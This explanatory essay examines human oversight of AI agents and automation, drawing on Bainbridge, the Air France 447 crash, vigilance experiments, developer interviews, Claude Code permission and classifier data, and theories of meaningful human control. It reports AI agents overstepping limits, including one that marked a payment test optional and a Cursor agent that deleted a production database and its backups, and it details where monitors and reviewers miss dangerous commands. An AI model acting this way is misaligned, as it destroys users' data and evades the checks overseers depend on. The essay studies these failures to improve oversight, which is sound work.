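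A team could remove human supervision gradually. Suppose it lets an agent fix failing tests. One test fails at random and wastes everyone's time, so the team also lets the agent mark unreliable tests as optional. Six months later, the agent marks a payment test as optional because it has failed three times in a week, and the team ships a release with a real payment bug. Each time the team gave the agent more authority, the decision made sense. Barnes and colleagues call this problem autonomy escalation and treat how to limit it as an open question.

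One response is to attach duties to each increase in authority. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, define each level *k* by three sets:

*A*ₖ = (*T*ₖ read, *T*ₖ write, *G*ₖ)

The two *T* sets contain the tools the agent may use, one set for reading information and the other for making changes. *G* is the set of gates it cannot bypass, such as policy checks and human approvals. At a low level, the write set is empty. Before adding the command that turns a feature off, for example, a team would have to add gates that test the change on a small share of users and reverse it if errors rise. Each level also has a spending limit, rollback duties and records for a later audit.

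Bilal and colleagues reviewed work published up to August 2026 and found fairly strong evidence for agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence as agents came closer to changing configurations and running closed loops. Teams that extend an agent from diagnosis to repair therefore rely more on their own gates and less on published results.

### Placing human decisions by risk

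The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an agreement on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing agents. The report accepts that once agents carry out long chains of actions, people cannot approve each one. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen based on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Elsewhere, people can monitor the agent, review actions in batches or use other AI systems to help them. As an agent proves reliable, its operators can relax the approval requirements.

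Singapore's own framework for agents suggests four triggers for asking a person:

- the decision has high stakes
- the action is irreversible
- the agent is behaving unusually
- the action crosses a boundary that the user has set

A supervisor must also be able to act on what she sees. According to the companion report, people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, using controls that the agent cannot tamper with. An off switch that works by sending the agent a message asking it to stop would not meet this requirement.

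The document records the agreed views of its contributors, some of whom work for companies that sell agents. It has no measurements of how much harm graded approval prevents, but simple arithmetic shows why grading by risk makes sense.

### When an approval step pays

Let *p* be the probability that a proposed action is wrong, *q* the probability that a reviewer catches a wrong action, and *L* the harm that it would do. On average, review prevents harm worth *pqL* per action. It pays if:

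*pqL* > *c* + *td* + (1 − *p*)*fb*

Here *c* is the cost of the reviewer's time, *t* is the delay in minutes, and *d* is the cost per minute of delay. Reviewers also block some correct actions, with probability *f*, and each such mistake costs *b*.

These numbers are invented for illustration. One action in fifty is wrong, so *p* is 0.02, and the reviewer catches half of the wrong ones, so *q* is 0.5. Her time costs 25 per action. Each action waits ten minutes for review, and each minute of delay costs 20, for a total of 200. She also blocks 5% of correct actions, and each of those blocks costs 500, which adds an average of about 25 per action. Review therefore costs about 250 per action.

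| Action | Harm if wrong (*L*) | Benefit of review | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old customer records | 100,000 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Restart one replica | 2,000 | 20 | 250 |
| Switch databases during an outage costing 10,000 a minute | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100,050 |

Review is worthwhile when the harm from a bad action exceeds 25,000, so it is justified for the deletion but not for the restart. Reversibility lowers this harm, *L*. If the team can undo a bad restart in a few minutes, the harm stops there, whereas deleted records may be lost permanently.

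During the outage, the same ten-minute review costs 100,000 in lost service, a hundred times its benefit. It would be worth its cost only if it took less than six seconds. Even if a wrong switch also prolonged the outage by an hour, raising *L* to 700,000, the benefit would be only 7,000. Waiting for approval during such an outage makes sense only when a mistake could cost more than about 10 million, as it might if the action could destroy the only copy of the company's data.

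With the same numbers, reviewing selectively is better than reviewing everything. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions a month outside outages, 50 of them like the deletion and 950 like the restart. Reviewing all of them prevents 69,000 of harm but costs 250,000, while reviewing only the 50 prevents 50,000 and costs 12,500.

A team can also do the review before an emergency. If an engineer spends ten hours testing an automatic database switch, at 150 an hour, the work costs 1,500, or 30 per use over 50 uses, and the review adds no delay during an outage. She is in the outer loop because she has approved the rule instead of each action. This works only for situations she can foresee. If an unfamiliar fault causes an expensive outage, the team must still either wait for a slow decision or act without a check.

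The formula relies on averages, which can mislead a company that could not survive a single loss of 10 million. Such a company might reasonably pay for more review than the formula recommends, just as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

### What happens as errors become rarer

If the agent improves until one action in a thousand is wrong, reviewing a deletion prevents 50 of harm on average but costs 250. With the other numbers unchanged, review costs more than the harm it prevents once *p* falls below 0.005, or one error in 200 actions. This supports the idea that agents can be given more freedom as their error rate falls.

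Showing that an agent has reached that point takes a long time, though. Even if the agent makes no errors, a team must review about 600 of its actions to be 95% confident that its error rate is below one in 200. At 50 deletions a month, that takes a year. The result holds only if the agent and its work stay the same, and a company may well replace the underlying model within the year.

Until then, the case for review depends on *q*, the share of errors that the reviewer catches. In the deletion example, review is no longer worthwhile if *q* falls from 0.5 to below 0.125. The calculation treats *p* and *q* as independent, but a reviewer who almost never sees an error may stop looking carefully. Psychologists have tested this possibility in experiments. If the reviewer relies on the agent's summary, she is also likely to miss the errors that the agent missed.

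A reviewer who checks ten actions each working day sees an error about once a week if one action in fifty is wrong, but only about once every five months if one in a thousand is. Supervisory control works as its advocates intend only if she is still paying attention when an error appears.

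## Whether people watching automation can catch its failures

A supervisor is useful only if she notices that the machine has gone wrong and does something that helps. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied the operators of industrial plants, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a process makes both harder. Researchers who study AI agents still cite her.

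### The operator's leftover job

Bainbridge's argument starts with designers, who think operators are unreliable and inefficient and try to eliminate them. Designers make mistakes too, and she says these can be a major source of operating problems. They also automate only the tasks they know how to automate. Operators are left with the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support for doing them. Mostly, operators have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

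Taking over requires skill at controlling the plant by hand. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Without practice, operators first get worse at judging the size and timing of corrections, so someone who has watched an automatic plant for years may control it like a beginner. If a reading then looks strange, she cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she misjudged her last correction. She also takes over when something has already broken and the usual actions may not work, so she needs more skill than she would on an ordinary shift.

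An operator who takes over from automation needs to know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act on an alarm at once doesn't have that time. She may also lack general knowledge of the plant, because people learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never have had that experience.

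Bainbridge thought people could not monitor a system for long when almost nothing happens. An alarm can do it for them, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write down the readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can copy numbers without taking them in. A deeper problem is that operators cannot follow each of the computer's decisions as it happens, because the company installed the computer to decide faster and better than they do. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

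Monitoring automation is also dull, yet it carries a lot of responsibility. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be there on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

If this is right, the most reliable systems need the most operator training, because they give people the least practice. Bainbridge still wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

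### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot disconnected and the two copilots had to fly by hand, at night and in turbulence. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier.

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
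|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One copilot takes the controls and begins to raise the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other says that they have lost the speed readings |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The copilot at the controls mostly raised it instead. Soon after the captain came back, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The recorded speeds then became invalid and the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the copilot did lower the nose, which was the right correction, the speeds became valid and the warning came back on. The aircraft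 crashed, and everyone on board died.

The crew noticed at once that the autopilot had disconnected, but they failed to take over successfully. The copilot's roll commands swung almost from one limit of the stick to the other, much like the overcorrections of Bainbridge's out-of-practice operator. French investigators, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, attributed this to the startle effect and "the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection". According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude or with unreliable speed readings. FlightGlobal reports that this lack of training made the problem worse.

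The copilots had never practised flying by hand at that height, because the autopilot normally did it, so they hadn't simply lost the skill through disuse. The accident supports Bainbridge's claim that reliable automation calls for more training, and it shows how a misleading alarm can keep people from working out what is wrong. A single accident can't show how often crews fail in this way.

Researchers call the general difficulty the "out-of-the-loop performance problem". People who take over from a machine do worse than people who were controlling all along, because they are out of practice and have lost track of what is going on. The name refers to attention and skill, so it can apply even to people who are able to intervene. The Air France pilots were on the loop throughout the flight, in the plain sense that they could take over whenever they wanted.

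### Experiments on watching machines

Bainbridge based her claim about monitoring on the work of Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who studied why military radar operators missed signals in the 1940s. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps and press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. The pointer made about twelve double jumps in each half hour of a two-hour watch. People missed about 16% of them in the first half hour and more than 25% in each later one.

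Bainbridge wrote that people cannot keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour. This claim is stronger than Mackworth's figures support, since his watchers still caught almost three quarters of the jumps at the end. But they knew that another jump would come within minutes, whereas a supervisor of good automation may wait months for a failure.

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people catch automation failures while doing other work. In a simple flight simulator, 24 people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. The system's reliability stayed the same for half of them and kept switching between high and low for the others. After about 20 minutes, the first group caught only about a third of the missed faults, compared with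 about four fifths in the second. In a further experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they caught nearly all the faults.

Psychologists call the first group's behaviour complacency, which means checking a machine too little because it has been working well. A related problem is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's advice instead of looking for other evidence. The second experiment suggests that complacency depends a lot on what else the person has to do. Pilots who also have to answer the radio, and engineers who also have to write their own code, are in the same position as the people who missed most of the faults.

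In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied how people take over when automation fails. Their participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. The system advised some participants and made the decisions for others. When it failed, participants who had relied on more automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide. Endsley and Kiris thought this was mainly because they had been receiving information passively. This implies that people stay better informed when they choose actions themselves than when they watch a machine choose.

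Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 such experiments in 2014. More automation generally improved performance and reduced workload while the automation worked, but made people perform worse when it failed. This decline was most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. That supports the approach of Amazon's Kiro team, where the agent diagnoses faults and an engineer chooses the repair.

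In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone analyzed 106 experiments on people working with AI to see whether a person and a machine together do better than either alone, which none of the experiments above tested. On average, the combination beat the person alone but did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

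A person who overrides an accurate AI can make the results worse. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a person 70%, and the person replaces one in ten of the AI's answers with her own. If she cannot tell which of its answers are wrong, the combination is right 88% of the time. She improves on the AI only if her corrections fall mostly on its mistakes.

The experiments in that analysis mostly used systems that gave advice or a prediction. Work with agents is more mixed, since a person can also supply information that the agent lacks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which collaboration with an agent improved performance for both real and simulated users, though communication problems added steps in the simulated condition. So the 2024 average is of little use for judging a particular job without knowing what the person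 can contribute.

### How programmers oversee AI agents

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether programmers notice a coding agent's mistakes. Each of 36 participants did programming tasks with the agent. Its code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks didn't detect.

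Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the silent defects, even though many were highly confident in their review. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the defect. For example, running a program on a normal list of orders does not test how it handles an empty one. Others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

Dissanayake and colleagues had first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom watched YouTube while the agent worked. Several did not notice that they had stopped paying attention until something went visibly wrong. One said that an invented citation "snapped me out of it". These accounts support Bainbridge's old recommendation that automatic systems should fail obviously. She noted that a controller can compensate for a developing fault, which hides the fault until the controller can no longer compensate.

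Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise agents in their normal work. They found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before giving an agent a task, planning the work with it, watching it run, and reviewing the result. Developers rarely watched agents run. Most never looked closely at an agent's reasoning as it worked, and noticed trouble from indirect signs such as an unusually long run.

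They mainly relied on reviewing the result, and they took shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. The developer reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Such a review can catch lines that look wrong to a newcomer, but few of the mistakes that only an experienced Go programmer would recognise.

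Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary adaptations, because nobody can examine everything an agent does. Some developers were much stricter with important code, and one reported reading and approving every line. The interviews recorded what developers said they do, so they cannot show how many errors developers miss. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, and all of them tended to give agents small tasks.

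Agents have since been working for longer between reviews, at least in the most ambitious uses. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the longest 0.1% of work stretches by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted more than 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. The typical stretch still took about 45 seconds.

Even close watching may not catch a failure in time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor that deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. A developer who glanced at the screen once a minute would probably have seen only the result. A developer watching continuously would have had to read the command, understand it and find the stop button within those nine seconds.

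### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code originally asked for permission before each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests, which the company takes as a sign that many users click without reading. That may well be true, but the rate would also be this high if users read every request and almost all were harmless.

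Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. Two very different reviewers could have the same approval rate:

| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests rejected | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Harmless requests rejected | 10 of 980 | 29 of 980 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and suggests that users examine plans more carefully than single actions. That is plausible, but a plan also contains more to disagree with. A user might reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach, but she has few reasons to reject a request to list the files in a folder.

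The 97% also leaves out requests that users chose not to be asked about. As of June 2026, 62% of users had at some point either turned the permission checks off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Interruptions are somewhat better evidence of attention, because a person has to decide to stop the agent. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still pay attention but supervise differently.

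Part of the increase may occur because users who have turned approvals off have to interrupt to stop a bad action, though, while users who approve each action can just reject it. Many interruptions are also unrelated to errors. The most common reason, at 32%, was to give missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had what they needed.

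A fall in interventions is just as ambiguous. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because there was less to correct. Measuring the share of errors people catch requires knowing which actions were wrong.

### A planted dangerous command

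Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it was measuring. Approving the command did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the dangerous command. An automatic classifier, which labels actions as dangerous or safe, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In the earlier example of deleting customer records, review paid for itself only if the reviewer caught at least 12.5% of wrong actions, so these testers would have been worth their cost at the start of a session but not later.

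Anthropic's figures also make it possible to work out how much a person would add to the classifier:

| Who blocked the command | Number of commands |
|---|---|
| Both | 137 |
| Classifier only | 800 |
| Person only | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

If either the people or the classifier could block a command, they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. People caught only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They were therefore least useful on those commands, perhaps because they looked the least alarming.

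How the person and the automated system are combined matters as much as how good each is. If either can block a command, adding the person cannot reduce the number of dangerous commands stopped, though she can also block harmless ones. If the person alone had decided, 86% of the commands would have gone through. This helps explain how adding a person can make a good system worse, as it often did in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues analysed.

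The result comes from the company that makes the classifier and wants people to use it. The testers worked in a project that wasn't theirs, and an engineer might read a command more carefully if it could destroy her own work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop after 50 requests, because someone who clicks through quickly reaches the fiftieth request sooner, so the later requests may have gone mostly to careless testers.

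The study also does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked. This matters because a program that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones but been useless. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that the classifier is better than requiring constant human approval. But he points out that it still lets through 11% of the dangerous actions, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

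### Removing the watcher

One conclusion from this evidence is that a person who approves almost every action should no longer be asked to approve each one. In August 2026 Anthropic began making the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking for approval.

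Anthropic supports the change with data from real use. It had an AI model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The sample contains only flagged sessions, so the figures aren't rates of harm across all sessions.

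Another argument for removing an ineffective watcher is that she gives everybody else false confidence. If a team believes an engineer is checking every command, it may not build a better safeguard. The legal and policy scholar Ben Green makes a similar criticism of laws that require human oversight.

Somebody still has to find out whether the classifier has stopped working or never recognised a certain kind of danger, which is Bainbridge's question about who monitors the alarm. That person now works in an outer loop, testing the classifier and correcting its rules. She can do this when she has time to think, without having to notice one bad command among hundreds.

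Willison draws a different lesson from the remaining 11%, which is to run agents where they have no access to data or tools they could use to do harm. An agent that cannot reach the production database cannot delete it, regardless of what the classifier or the engineer would have decided. But this restriction also prevents useful work such as repairing production systems, which requires the ability to change them.

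Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to production systems. The tester study gives little support for this recommendation if the review is one of a long series of approval requests. The recommendation is easier to defend if the engineer knows the system, sees few requests and has time to consider each.

### Redesigning the watcher's job

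Bainbridge concluded that if people fail because the job gives them no practice, poor information and nothing to do, designers should change the job. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or training them on simulators if that was impractical. She also wanted displays that show the target as well as the current value, and training in general strategies for faults nobody has seen before.

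*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later response to Bainbridge's paper, defends this view. It treats the variability of human behaviour as an indispensable asset, without which few of the usual remedies would work. The designer who wanted to remove the operator saw the same variability as a defect. Both can be right, since improvising may help a person handle an unfamiliar situation but cause errors in a familiar one.

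Researchers have tested some of these remedies. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy used the engine-gauge task again to see whether a short period of manual work helps. The participants detected few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. The experimenters then had some of them manage the gauges by hand for ten minutes before turning the automation back on. Afterwards, this group caught significantly more failures than those who had watched throughout.

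That directly supports Bainbridge's hands-on period, though the experiment lasted only three half-hour sessions. A software team could copy it by having engineers diagnose every tenth incident without the agent. If an agent takes 5 minutes per incident and an engineer takes 60, the average time per incident would rise from 5 minutes to 10.5. The team would have to decide whether keeping engineers able to do the work when the agent fails is worth the extra time. One of the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed already felt that his or her coding skills were getting rusty.

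Better information can help too, but the results depend on the task. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath in which computer advice made performance worse, because operators still made the decision themselves and also had to check the computer. In another, by Ephrath and Young, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complicated cockpit simulator. Help from a machine seems most useful when the person is busy. Bainbridge also wondered whether a display that is too easy to read might teach the operator less, since people remember best what they had to think about. An agent's easy-to-read summary of an incident could have the same drawback.

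*Looks Fine to Me* gives the clearest recent sign that the information people are given affects what they catch, because programmers who missed silent defects found the ones that made a check fail. The study did not test a new display, though, and a check that can detect a defect can usually block the code without anybody's help. Bainbridge made a similar point about displays in 1983, writing that a computer that can generate the correct values should also be able to do the monitoring. People add most where no check exists, for instance when they know that an invoice doesn't match what the company agreed with a customer.

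The remaining remedy is to ask people for fewer decisions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API appear to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need about 8 approvals if it asked only about irreversible actions. The estimate is rough because an AI model judged each action separately, and a series of reversible actions can together have a permanent effect.

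Fewer requests would not be enough. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers let through about five in six of the dangerous commands. Each request would also have to make the reviewer think about what the command would do. When she sees only a long command, she can judge mainly whether it looks normal. If the request includes a description of the effect, such as deleting 40,000 customer records that have no backup, she can judge whether that is what she wanted. That description has to come from something other than the agent's own account, or it will repeat the agent's mistake.

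Reviewing plans is another way to ask people for fewer, larger decisions. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed put a lot of effort into plans, partly to save themselves work later. A person who approves a plan has made a decision that matters and has probably understood it. But she catches only the errors in the plan, and some of the developers then assumed that the agent had followed it.

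An agent could also choose when to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be asking at the right moments. An agent that fails to detect its own misunderstanding of a task has no reason to ask, and its work may look finished to the reviewer as well.

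## Responsibility and the legal right to human control

Some writers would keep people in control of certain decisions even if machines would decide better. They argue that when a decision harms someone, a person should have to answer for it, and that a lower error rate is no substitute for that accountability.

Suppose a telephone company uses a program to disconnect customers who don't pay. When staff made these decisions, 50 of every 1,000 disconnections were mistakes, compared with 20 for the program (these figures are invented). One of the 20 customers wrongly disconnected has a father whose medical alarm stopped working along with the line. She wants to know why this happened and who is responsible, but nobody at the company decided to disconnect her.

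In the debate about weapons, some people hold that letting a machine decide whether a person lives or dies is wrong in principle, however advanced the machine is. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) names the Holy See among them. Few people would object in principle to a machine deciding the amount of a telephone bill, so the argument for human control of ordinary software depends mainly on responsibility.

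### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argues that it is unfair to blame someone for an outcome she couldn't control. Control here means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. He says this principle gives clear answers for ordinary machines. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, because everybody knows a candle can start a fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

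Sometimes nobody is to blame for a failure. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, people would call it an accident and share the cost through taxes or insurance.

Matthias thinks machines that learn will make such cases much more common. One of his examples is a lift that analyzes traffic in an office tower and adjusts its own settings to shorten the average wait. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. No operator told the lift to do this, and the manufacturer can point out that the lift has changed its settings since it was installed. Even a mathematical proof that the average wait will approach the shortest possible one doesn't predict how long a particular person will wait. Because the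 lift learns by trial and error, it has to make some mistakes to work at all.

A fixed program is different, because its programmer can read every line and explain what it did. If an autoscaler adds too many replicas, an engineer can recalculate its steps from the formula and find the false assumption behind them. She cannot do this for an AI agent that restarted a database, because the agent's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers in a neural network, which nobody can read as a list of rules. The agent's model may not learn while it works, so the lift example fits it only partly, but Matthias makes the point about unreadable networks separately.

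He doesn't recommend keeping a person in the loop, though his argument is often taken as a reason to do so. He describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to confirm each diagnosis would be pointless, since a clinic with an expert wouldn't need the program. He also thinks society won't give up such machines. He wants some other way of dealing with the gap, in both morality and law.

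### Holding the owner responsible

An obvious reply is that somebody chose to use the machine. The telephone company bought the program, knew it would make mistakes and saves money by using it. It can be responsible for that choice even if it couldn't have predicted which customers the program would wrongly disconnect. Matthias accepts something close to this in a footnote, where he says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings. He considers this a separate point, because there may have been no safer kind of lift to sell.

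Whether the reply works depends on what "responsible" means. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some kinds of legal liability require only that a person or company had fairly simple causal control over events. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act differently.

Compensation is therefore the easy part, and it doesn't require an operator. A law could make the company pay £200 for every wrongful disconnection, regardless of fault. At 20 disconnections a month, the company would pay £4,000 a month, which would give it a reason to improve the program.

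Blame is harder to assign. If a careful company tests a program thoroughly and it still fails in a way nobody foresaw, the company should probably pay, but nobody may have behaved badly. That isn't necessarily a problem, because accidents without a culprit existed long before computers. Failing to assign blame matters more when somebody was careless and the system's complexity hides it.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, cites four obstacles to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified in 1996. So many people work on a program that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible, developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. All four are reasons to make owners legally answerable. Adding an operator would remove none of these obstacles and would give the owner one more person to blame.

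### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons wanted a stricter standard than having a person somewhere in the loop. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on British weapons. They say the phrase still has no generally accepted definition.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed an account of meaningful human control that engineers could design for. They start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their actions. A person with severe agoraphobia may see someone in the street who needs help, know that he ought to go out, and still be unable to. His decisions don't respond to his reasons, so he isn't fully responsible for staying indoors. Fischer and Ravizza also require that the way of deciding be the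 person's own, which rules out brainwashing.

The first condition is called "tracking" when applied to a machine. The machine must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change if they did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

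A disconnection program that looks only at unpaid balances can fail in the same way. Suppose the company wants to disconnect customers who can pay but won't, without endangering anyone.

| Situation | What the company would want | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| The customer pays after a reminder | Leave the line on | Leaves it on |
| The customer can pay but ignores every reminder | Disconnect | Disconnects |
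| The bank sent her payment to the wrong account | Leave the line on | Disconnects |
| A medical alarm depends on the line | Leave the line on and call her | Disconnects |

Tracking doesn't require a person to approve each disconnection. A program that also checked for disputed payments and medical alarms could get all four cases right. A clerk who saw only names and balances would make the same two mistakes as the original program.

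The second condition, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the machine to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others can rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets both requirements. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

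The telephone company could easily make this mistake. Its engineers know the program ignores medical alarms but assume customer service checks for them. The head of customer service accepts responsibility for disconnections but thinks the engineers have dealt with alarms. If the engineers showed her the four cases before she authorised the program, she would meet both parts. Responsibility for a bad disconnection would then trace back to her decision, much as a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash traces back to his decision to drink.

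On this account, a person in an outer loop can have meaningful control without seeing individual decisions. Some scholars in the weapons debate disagree and insist that a person decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda, by contrast, argues that commanders can keep enough control by following NATO's targeting procedures in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can exercise control from a distance but doubt that existing procedures are enough. A commander would have to judge how accurate the weapon is, whether it can obey the laws of war in that particular place, whether the enemy could hack it and whether his staff could switch it off in time.

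The head of customer service has an easier task because she can test a fixed rule on a few dozen cases. An engineer who authorises an AI agent to repair production systems is closer to the commander's position, because she can test only some of the things the agent might do.

Changing the surroundings can make a program's task easier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving self-driving cars their own lanes if the cars cannot deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians. The telephone company could keep emergency calls and medical alarms working on disconnected lines, so the program would no longer have to recognise the most dangerous cases.

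Meaningful control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions, and so would a telephone company that didn't care about medical alarms. The definition also doesn't specify whose reasons count or how reliably the machine must respond to them, so two inspectors who accept it could still disagree about whether the disconnection program passes. This makes the definition more useful as a guide for designers than as a legal test.

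### Someone who can answer

The customer whose line went dead wants an explanation from someone who can do something about it. Responsibility ordinarily includes giving that explanation. Matthias describes a responsible person as one who should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly notes that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and that complex systems make it harder to give one.

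The claim is especially strong against governments, because citizens cannot switch to another provider. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, explains that officials such as judges and social workers face conflicting demands to treat everyone by the same rules and to respond to each person's circumstances. An algorithm is good at applying rules consistently, but it cannot adjust its criteria for a case its designers never considered. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be judged by an algorithm, as well as an argument against a general right to a human decision.

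To answer a customer properly, the employee must be able to see what the program relied on, understand the rule it applied and restore the line if the rule produced a bad result. Speaking to an employee who can only confirm that the system closed the account does not give the customer a proper answer.

Because the employee doesn't need to have approved the disconnection beforehand, the customer's claim supports a right of appeal more than an approval step. Appeals don't slow the loop down, but they put the burden on people who have already been harmed, as Green points out, and many of them won't know how to appeal. If only 5 of the 20 wrongly disconnected customers appeal, the other 15 stay cut off even if every appeal succeeds. The company could reach more of them by calling before it disconnects anyone.

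### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the system's reputation.

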